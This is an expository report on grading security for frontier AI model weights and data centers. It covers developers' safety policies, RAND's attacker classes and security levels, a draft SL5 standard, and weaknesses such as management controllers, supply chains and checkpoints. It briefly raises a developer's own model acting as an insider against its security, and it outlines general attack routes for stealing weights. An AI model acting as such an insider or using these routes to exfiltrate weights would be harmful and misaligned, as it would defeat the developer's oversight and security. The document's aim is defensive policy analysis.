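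All of these thresholds leave a lot to judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" that the companies did not define in measurable terms. Anthropic's current wording has the same problem, since two honest testers could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice.

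### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. It removed that language in version 3.0, in February 2026. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in detail in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The company remains committed to its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to maintain a public list of nonbinding safety goals. SL4 security became a recommendation to the industry, as did the "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

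Some stronger promises remain, but they depend on competitors' models and protections. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them or delay development until it can.

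Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and lower it if competitors did, whereas now it starts from a lower level and raises it if they do or if it has a clear lead. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they doubted that it would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company won't follow.

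Anthropic plainly says it will maintain ASL-3 or something at least as strong, so the blogger thezvi overstates when he writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". His claim is more accurate as a prediction, because Anthropic's board can approve a new version whenever it likes after consulting the company's oversight trust, and Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after the rewrite. Hosts and customers can't rely much on a minimum standard that the regulated company can rewrite.

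Anthropic has since taken steps that its policy did not clearly require. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security, including the protection of its weights. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. An outsider could not have predicted these steps by reading the policy.

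### When open models can do the same

Anyone can download an open-weight model. If a thief can download a model as capable as the one he plans to steal, the theft gives him little new ability to hurt people, and heavy protection seems wasteful. On this view, the consequence of theft is only the harm it adds:

added harm = expected harm with the stolen model − expected harm with the best open model

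Suppose a group planning a biological attack would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded. Its chance of success is 3 percent with a stolen model and 2 percent with the best open one. The expected deaths are 300 and 200, so the theft adds 100. If a later open model also gives the group a 3 percent chance, the theft adds no expected deaths.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months. If dangerous abilities spread at that pace, a developer would need its strongest protection for a new model for only about four months. Data center leases last for years, and a landlord could reasonably ask why he should build such strong security for a model that open-weight models would match within months.

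But the lag is an estimate of general ability. A model that matches the frontier in mathematics and programming may be much worse at biology, for instance because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. To find out, a tester has to give both models the same dangerous tasks. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Although this is a different comparison from Epoch's, it is a reason not to write a single number of months into a standard.

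Four months is also long enough to do a lot of damage. A thief who uses the model to design a pathogen in the second month still has the design after everyone else catches up. A competitor that steals a frontier model gets a head start on building the next one, so the lag may shrink.

Measuring the harm that theft adds can also lead developers to relax their protections as the world becomes more dangerous. In the biological attack example, the added harm fell from 100 deaths to zero when the open model caught up, while the expected deaths without any theft rose from 200 to 300. Each developer could then justify weaker protections by pointing to the others' models. Even a leaked model would be a reason to protect similar models less. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

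Anthropic's current policy allows this kind of reasoning but makes it more visible. If the company thinks models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it has to explain in its risk report how its models and protections compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the oversight trust have to approve the report.

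If independent testers find that a model anyone can already download is just as good at the specific dangerous tasks, the confidentiality grade for a private model could fall, because more security around the private copy won't prevent much misuse by thieves. The integrity grade should stay where it is, because tampering with the private model would still harm a hospital that uses it, even if similar models are available.

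### A model that stays inside the company

A developer might keep a model to itself and use it to speed up AI research. A standard that applied only to released models would miss this model. Customers could not misuse it, but a thief could run as many copies as his chips allowed and use them much like a research staff. He would need many chips to benefit, so theft by a state or a rival developer would matter more than theft by a small criminal group.

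Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers this case but is hard to measure. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI development nine times more effective each year. The rate has doubled if one year brings two normal years of progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

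By then it may be late to start strengthening security. The policy says that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible. Until it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had an earlier threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It now has to make a similar judgment about a higher capability threshold. In its list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) says it is plausible that its systems will automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

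Outsiders have few ways to check that judgment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the separate framework the company wrote to comply with the law has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". The voluntary policy is stronger here because it commits Anthropic to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analyzed.

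That still leaves a period in which the new model can work on its successor. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day limit on using newly trained, more capable models for this purpose. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. A graded standard could use the same pause to grade the model before its weights go to any other site.

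### A danger that somebody finds after release

Tests can miss an ability a model already has. In its 2024 review of its own work, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small. Users can also make an unchanged model more dangerous by giving it better tools.

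Suppose a developer grades a model Moderate and sends it to ten sites that meet the Moderate standard. Five months later, an outside researcher shows that the model can help a novice make a nerve agent. The developer can raise the grade that day, but the hosts will need longer to upgrade their sites. Until they do, the developer has to withdraw the weights from sites that don't meet the new standard or accept protection below the minimum. Upgrading the sites also wouldn't secure a copy stolen in the third month, or weights the developer had already published.

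If tests can't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, a standard can assume that it does. The developer then has to show that the model lacks the ability before using a cheaper site, which also gives the developer a reason to run better tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under this rule, some harmless models will spend months under heavy security. But a developer can relax unnecessary protection later, whereas it can't recover stolen weights. Contracts with hosts should also say who pays for a security upgrade and how quickly the weights must be moved if the host can't upgrade.

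### The grade for Sites A, B and C

The following constructed scale keeps the lower grades of FIPS 199 and splits its High grade in two, using harms like those in the developers' thresholds.

| Grade | What could happen if somebody stole or altered the model |
|---|---|
| Low | Minor losses |
| Moderate | Serious losses to the developer or its customers, but no deaths |
| High | Break-ins at many ordinary companies, or help for novices in making known weapons |
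| Extreme | Help in making novel weapons, or the automation of AI research |

The invented model is graded High because it can break into ordinary corporate networks. Suppose the inconclusive tests on biological weapons clearly showed that it couldn't replace a top specialist but left open whether it could help a novice make a known weapon. That unresolved question also counts as High. The model is useful to AI researchers but nowhere near replacing them, so nothing puts it in Extreme. No open model has matched it at breaking into networks, so there is no case for a reduction. By the high-water mark, the consequence grade is High.

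Site A, which the developer owns, the leased hall at Site B and the cloud company's service at Site C all get High, because a thief who copies the weights from any of them has the same file and can do the same harm with it. If the developer sold Site A to the cloud company and leased it back, the grade would stay the same because the harm would. FIPS 199 treats ownership the same way, since it covers information that others hold on an agency's behalf.

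What a site holds affects its grade. Site A would keep its grade even if the developer deleted the finished weights there, because it also has the old checkpoints, and a late checkpoint can be just as dangerous. If the developer sent Site C a smaller model that clearly failed the tests for dangerous abilities, instead of the full one, Site C could drop to Moderate.

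## Threat: grading by the attackers to be stopped

Developers can't choose a model's security measures from a High consequence rating alone, because they also need to know which attackers to stop. The federal building standard covers attackers in a restricted report. For AI developers, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a public scale that sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level to stop each one.

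The scale covers only theft of the weights. The levels don't measure protection against sabotage or against misuse by customers.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, or OCs. The table gives the rough upper limit of what each can put into one operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
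| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Crime syndicates, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, including experts in spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
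| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

These grades apply to operations, not countries. A state that gives one officer three weeks to look into a developer is running an OC2 operation. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get OC5 effort. A frontier developer can safely assume that some state is interested in its model, but it is harder to judge whether the model is worth one of those few top-priority operations.

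Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against them takes about the same investment, although the defenses only partly overlap.

### How experts judged what each class could do

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights. Most had a documented case of real use. RAND included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

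| Category | Vectors | What defenders have to guard |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Software with known or undiscovered flaws |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Passwords, keys and accounts |
| Undermining access control | 4 | The login and encryption systems themselves |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | Forgotten copies, wrong settings, weaker ways in |
| AI-specific | 5 | Machine-learning software and the model's answers |
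| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Isolated networks, cables, signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Buildings and devices, even against soldiers |
| Supply chain | 3 | Vendors, equipment and outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Staff whom somebody might bribe, threaten or plant |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain. The experts commented on draft scores and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are rough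 averages of opinion.

The scores helped decide the level at which each protection is introduced, which is generally the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. For example, if a vector scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, protection against it would start at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that fears only criminals can ignore those eight, and its security team may never have thought about them.

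The experts largely agreed about purely digital attacks and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and break-ins, and about what OC4 and OC5 can do. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers who matter most to a frontier developer. RAND warns that the scores may be too low. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of never became public. States also reuse their tools, so each further operation takes fewer resources than the first.

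Even an accurate score describes only a single attempt. If a site stops 90 percent of OC4 operations, one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. RAND defines SL4 as protection that can "likely" stop "most" standard OC4 operations, without giving a percentage or a number of attempts. A regulator enforcing SL4 would have to specify both.

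### What each level adds

Each security level (SL) should stop the OC with the same number, and each includes everything below it.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, an ordinary cloud data center |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, tracking of all copies, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
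| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, independently trusted hardware at critical points, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of ordinary good practice. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, defenders must assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, so they reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

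From SL4 up, defenders no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Where it is available, they also use confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to keep data unreadable to the machine's own operator. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again at SL5. If an attacker has a 1 in 5 chance of getting through each layer, he has a 1 in 25 chance of getting through two and a 1 in 625 chance of getting through four. This holds only if the layers are independent. If the same management plane controls all four, compromising it may be enough to get through them all.

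Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A site with SL4 software security but SL2 physical security offers only SL2 protection against attackers willing to enter the site in person.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit that Thiergart helps lead, is trying to turn the top level into something a developer could build. It published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes that adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, in this case starting from NIST's SP 800-53, which many high-security organizations already follow. This first version covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a developer could move to SL5 within six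 months of deciding to.

The draft is meant to stop an OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It also covers sabotage and research secrets, which the original scale does not. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect it to get more value from using its model internally than from selling access. This matters for the design because the SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so it can't serve the public.

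The network can span several buildings, including offices, but each has to follow the relevant parts of ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier against sound. Shielding blocks radio signals from the equipment inside. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

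This network contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave has to fit in one building. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs run there, so researchers have to try out new code elsewhere in the SL5 network, where AI systems can also run experiments in confined environments.

A hardware device limits how much data can leave an enclave per second. The hypothetical model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes. If the limit were 10,000 bytes per second, copying it out would take

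2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200,000,000 seconds, or about 6.3 years.

The same limit would allow roughly 1,700 English words of output per second, which is enough for a research team but far too few for millions of customers. At a million bytes per second, the theft would take 23 days. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, provided the model is much larger than the output its users need. A smaller or compressed copy would take less time to steal. The draft leaves the choice of limit to each developer.

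Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

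Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't investigate people the way a government can, so their vetting may not catch a state's spy. They also acknowledge that developers have no reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The draft still requires developers to isolate and screen outside data, and to fund research into better detection.

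The rules for moving data between enclaves may be the hardest to comply with. Enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly, and anything above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical drives. A developer that trains one model across several campuses might have to stop doing so, or find a training method that works with one delivery of drives a day. The paper leaves open whether encryption on a long-distance link would hold against a state, and it asks for evidence that could change the rule.

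### A data center that only answers requests

A site that never trains models can be much simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts behave as specified.

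RAND thinks developers can build such sites today with proven technology. Its 2024 report was less optimistic, but it covered internet-connected systems and off-the-shelf products. The new design avoids much of that difficulty because its connections are limited, its software is fixed and few people can physically get in. The proposed uses are national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next steps are detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that it would stop OC5 still rests on engineering arguments.

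Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, show how a designer might arrive at something similar. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, before looking at specific threats, and then removed every step and feature the data center could do without. Their design has no networking, runs only intermittently and serves users who can tolerate delays. They see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data center. If they are right, a host can't turn an ordinary cloud site into an SL5 site, however many upgrades it makes.

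### Guarding ideas as well as weights

A competitor that learns how a developer trains its models can apply the method to every model it later trains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a parallel set of five insight security levels (ISLs) against the same five classes of attacker. The study drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Its participants worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

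A hardware limit on outgoing data can't stop someone from remembering a short idea. The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At ISL2 the developer tells only the teams that need to know, and at ISL3 it sets up formal compartments and insider monitoring. ISL5 can include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. A developer can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

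### How far to trust the levels

The scale is organized expert opinion, and no one has validated it by having real OC4 or OC5 teams attack systems at each level. According to RAND, some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5.

A supporter can reply that the vast majority of the attack vectors come from real cases, and that a scale can't be validated until states have stolen some models. SL3 also requires a well-funded outside team to attack the system, and SL4 requires repeated attempts to get the weights out. These tests can show that a site falls short, but they are much weaker evidence that it is good enough, because no hired team has a state's budget, secret tools or willingness to break the law. I expect a site that passes them to be harder to steal from than one that fails, and a regulator can use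 the levels on that basis without believing that "SL4" stands for a measured probability.

A company can also claim a level without proving it. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer that has most of the SL3 measures can call itself "roughly SL3" and nobody can easily contradict it. The SL5 draft doesn't solve this yet. It lets a developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredit a building. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance. At a minimum, a claim should name the site and the model, give a date, list the missing measures and identify who checked it.

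Published estimates of where developers stand are much vaguer than that. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI laboratories could keep nation-state attackers from stealing weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and that companies are likely to spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. These are outside judgments, not audits, and they don't assign security levels. If "nation state" means an OC4 operation, the sites are below SL4, but if it means OC5, some of them could have reached SL4 and the criticism would still be correct.

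Expense and delay are stronger objections to SL5 than to the lower levels. A developer that gives up internet connections, trains in one building and waits for approval before running new code near the weights will probably work more slowly than a competitor that doesn't. It can limit the slowdown by putting only its most dangerous models in enclaves. But it has to commit to buildings and chips years before it knows whether it will need them, to prevent a theft that might never happen, so a company acting alone has good reason to hesitate. If every frontier developer had to meet the same requirement, the competitive disadvantage would mostly disappear, though useful research would still be delayed.

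### When the attackers use AI

RAND classifies attackers by people, time and money. AI weakens the connection between the three. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, or at most $100,000 per person. If AI agents could do a year of one person's digital work for $5,000, an OC3 group with $1 million could buy 200 years of work, twice what the OC4 operation has. An amateur with $1,000 could buy about ten weeks of skilled work, enough to reach OC2 or beyond.

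The price in this example is invented, but AI agents carried out a real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A hundred agents working in parallel can also do in days what a small human team would do in months, which leaves defenders less time to notice the attack.

AI agents can give a criminal group extra labor, but not an intelligence agency's legal cover, decades-old network of informants or people who can walk into a building. The group might be OC4 in attacks on software and still OC2 in physical break-ins. The scale can't represent this, because it has only one dimension and each class by definition has all the abilities of the class below it. A better version would grade attackers separately on digital, physical and human operations, using the categories that the experts have already scored.

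The digital scores also need regular updates. RAND described them as estimates of current feasibility and expected some to change substantially. Testers could run the best available AI agents against a copy of the defended network and record how far the agents get, with and without human help. Defining a class by the test it can complete, rather than as "ten professionals for several months", would keep the class meaningful when labor gets cheaper. The testers would have to replace the test whenever agents became too capable for it.

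Some defenses will stay effective longer than others as attackers use AI. A site that is safe only because finding its flaws takes too many expert hours becomes less safe when AI can do that work. A hardware limit on outgoing data still makes the two-terabyte theft take 6.3 years, however skilled the thief, unless he can get around the device or shrink the file. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first. A better model gives them an advantage, but they are at a disadvantage if a flaw takes weeks of testing to repair and only an afternoon to exploit.

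A developer's own model can also act as an insider, and the first draft from Thiergart and colleagues has no protections specific to that threat. Under OC3, insiders have a lot of access and comparatively little hacking skill. A model that writes a company's security software may have a lot of both, so SL3 could be too weak against it even when no state is involved.

### The threat grade for Sites A, B and C

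The invented model can break into ordinary corporate networks with little human help. A crime syndicate could make money with it, so the developer should expect attacks of at least OC3. Intelligence agencies would also want it, since breaking into networks is part of their work and the model isn't available for download. One of the most capable states would plausibly run an OC4 operation to steal it.

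OC5 is less plausible because the model is nowhere near replacing AI researchers, and a state that can mount a billion-dollar operation already has excellent hackers. The threat grade for theft is therefore OC4, which corresponds to SL4 protection. All three sites get the same grade, as they did for consequence.

This is stricter than the developers' policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework would call for only about SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks. At SL2, the hypothetical developer would rely on insiders, syndicates and states not making a serious attempt. That is unwise for a frontier model, though a developer could reasonably argue for SL3 if it had evidence that states already had equally good tools.

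The grade needs review when either the model or its attackers change. If a later version could automate AI research, a state might well make stealing it a top priority, and the grade would rise to OC5. If somebody published an open model that was just as good at breaking into networks, states would have less reason to steal the private one. But any amateur could then download the open model for help with attacks, so the developer would need better software defenses at all three sites.

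## Vulnerability: where AI data centers are weak

All three sites in the running example should be able to stop an OC4 attacker, such as an intelligence agency. How that attacker might get in depends on the site's weaknesses, and AI data centers have some that ordinary data centers lack.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. The standards include NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and the international standard ISO 27001. The foundation considers them effective in the settings they were written for, but finds six gaps where AI training differs. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with the supercomputers scientists use for simulations. It lists the threats to the computing environment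 and suggests possible solutions.

### Traffic too fast to inspect

A company usually puts firewalls where its network meets the internet and between its departments, to check passing data and block anything that looks dangerous. During AI training, most traffic stays inside the data center. The chips constantly exchange partial results, and their network cards can copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's. The foundation says these networks lack the usual places to inspect or block traffic.

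If 10,000 chips each send 50 gigabytes a second, an inspection system would have to read 500 terabytes a second, equal to 250 copies of the hypothetical two-terabyte model every second. One more copy sent to a machine that an attacker controls would hardly stand out.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which means checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This works well for an administrator's login or a request to open a file. They don't explain how to check every transfer between chips without slowing training.

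Controls are more practical at the points where data leaves a site. Guo and Tomlinson, like the SL5 draft, suggest limiting how fast data can leave high-security sites. That wouldn't work for the fast links between data centers that train one model together, and an attacker can try to intercept traffic on those links.

### Controllers below the operating system

Servers in a data center typically have a second, smaller computer on the motherboard, called a baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators can use it remotely to restart a crashed server, change how it starts up or update its firmware, the basic software stored in the hardware. The BMC runs independently of the server's operating system and connects to a separate management network.

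Most security software runs inside the operating system and can miss what happens below it. An attacker who takes over a BMC may be able to plant malicious startup firmware, which can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard drive. According to Guo and Tomlinson, some known BMC flaws leak login credentials and others give an attacker full remote access. The foundation warns that a compromise of the management plane can spread across a whole cluster.

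The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat the management network as "Tier 0", the class for systems that control everything else. Operators would isolate the network, monitor it where possible, restrict access to the BMCs and vet the firmware suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson also suggest a hardware root of trust, a component that attackers can't alter. It verifies the first piece of software before the server runs it, that software verifies the next piece, and so on. This should catch altered firmware but not somebody who uses a stolen password to give the BMC valid commands, so the site needs the isolated network as well.

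### Many parts from few suppliers

AI chips, network cards, switches and storage controllers all have their own firmware, and a backdoor in any of them could undermine the rest. Few companies make the most important AI hardware, so the foundation thinks its buyers have less leverage over suppliers' security than buyers of ordinary servers, who can switch suppliers. IAPS adds that AI data centers depend on some components from China. It wants governments to identify these and move their production to more trusted places.

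Attackers can also use software suppliers. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI developers use, through a malicious add-on called torchtriton.

The chips also have weaknesses. If nobody properly clears a chip's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the data left in it. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip. On AI chips, these flips can make a model much less accurate.

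The foundation recommends two modest remedies, vetting firmware suppliers and adopting update rules that fit the sensitivity of the site. One developer probably can't make a chip company open its firmware to inspection, but large buyers might be able to if they all followed the same standard.

### Backups that are also the model

A stolen checkpoint is a working copy of the model, unlike a stolen backup of an ordinary database, which exposes only the records it contains. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that existing standards don't do enough to control access to checkpoints or protect them from tampering. It recommends treating the systems that store them as high-privilege.

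A 60-day training run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 1,440 copies of the model. A developer that keeps only the latest ten and one from each full week ends with 18. The weekly copies are worth keeping because a saboteur may have been tampering with the model for days before anyone noticed.

### Stopping an attack without stopping the run

Disconnecting a suspicious computer to investigate it is more disruptive in a training cluster than in an office, because losing one machine can halt a run that takes weeks. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a one-day stop costs $4.8 million, so the manager will want to know that the alarm is real before disconnecting the machine.

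Sabotage of an AI cluster is hard to identify because it could at first look much like ordinary hardware failure. Guo and Tomlinson say hardware in these clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. Some defective chips also give wrong answers without any error message, a problem called silent data corruption. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the clusters' traffic.

The foundation recommends a common list of AI incidents, such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, with a response plan for each. A plan could specify who may stop a run and on what evidence. NIST plans to adapt its general guide to incident response and study what AI systems should log, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the road map warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. If they are right, some plans will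 have to let software stop the run.

### Signals that leak from the equipment

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and other signals that a nearby spy can sometimes use to work out what data a machine is processing. The Foundation for American Innovation says that, outside classified sites, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against this. It also considers physical attacks, including those on power and cooling systems, more relevant when the attacker is a state.

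Stealing terabytes of weights this way would be extremely difficult, but an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a spy who recovers one might be able to unlock a copy of the weights stolen by other means. The SL5 draft requires the shielding found in classified rooms. The foundation's main near-term recommendations don't include a cheaper alternative, which leaves a gap for sites that need more than ordinary protection but less than SL5.

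### What the two documents leave out

| Subject | Foundation's analysis | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes |
| Serving customers | No | Yes |
| Several tenants at one site | No | Yes |
| Building, power and cooling | Yes | No |
| Supply chain | Yes | Threats, but no dedicated solution |
| Staff | Insiders as a threat | Insiders as a threat, but no vetting rules |

The foundation considers only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so its analysis fits Site A much better than Sites B and C. Guo and Tomlinson cover shared sites and describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma": customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator must guard against malicious tenants. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, notes that Guo and Tomlinson treat security as a shared responsibility but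 emphasize what operators should do.

Neither document sorts sites into levels. Someone drafting a graded standard could use both to identify the risks to consider, but would still have to decide how much protection each level needs.

Comments on the NIST draft closed on September 25, 2026. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a revision or the companion work on buildings, supply chains and staff, which were on the agenda of its July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*. Its closest later publication is a September draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which covers systems that control physical equipment. The new edition adds building automation, but it is a general guide, and NIST has not presented it as the companion work.

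### One control with an overlay

The Foundation for American Innovation suggests closing the gaps with an overlay on NIST's recommended controls for federal systems graded High. The following example adapts the backup control in SP 800-53, with an invented AI-specific addition.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| General control | Back up the system's data at set intervals, and protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the copies. |
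| AI-specific addition | Treat each checkpoint as a full copy of the model. Record where it is, sign it cryptographically, and check the signature before loading it. Delete it when its retention period ends. Require two people to approve any transfer off the site. |
| Reason | A thief can run a stolen checkpoint, and a saboteur can corrupt the model by altering one that the developer later loads. |

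An auditor applying only the general control might approve a site that stores 1,440 encrypted checkpoints in three buildings. Storing them this way would protect well against fire but not against theft, so the addition sets a retention period and restricts transfers.

NIST is slowly writing its own overlays for AI. It plans five, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The one for developers matters most here because NIST intends it to link the SP 800-53 controls to the parts of a model that most need protection.

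NIST hoped to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. More than a year later, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive models, which are far from the main concern at a frontier data center. The project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

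Even finished overlays won't be a minimum standard by themselves. NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. A contract or a law would have to make them mandatory. According to the law firm's commentary, this has happened to other NIST publications, including SP 800-53, which some federal contractors must follow.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for developers that briefly explains the reason for each measure, has separate design-phase lists for computing in the cloud and on a company's own premises. The on-premises list includes guards, cameras, access logs kept for 90 days and the secure destruction of old hardware. The cloud list has none of these, presumably because the cloud company handles them. A tenant that followed only the cloud list might never check whether the cloud company does.

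RAND also recommends firewalls and intrusion detection for cloud training. These help at the edges of a cluster but don't secure traffic between chips. The guide offers the same foundational controls for image classifiers and text generators. It is a good starting list for a small company, but it doesn't specify how much more a frontier developer should do.

### Should a weaker site get a higher level?

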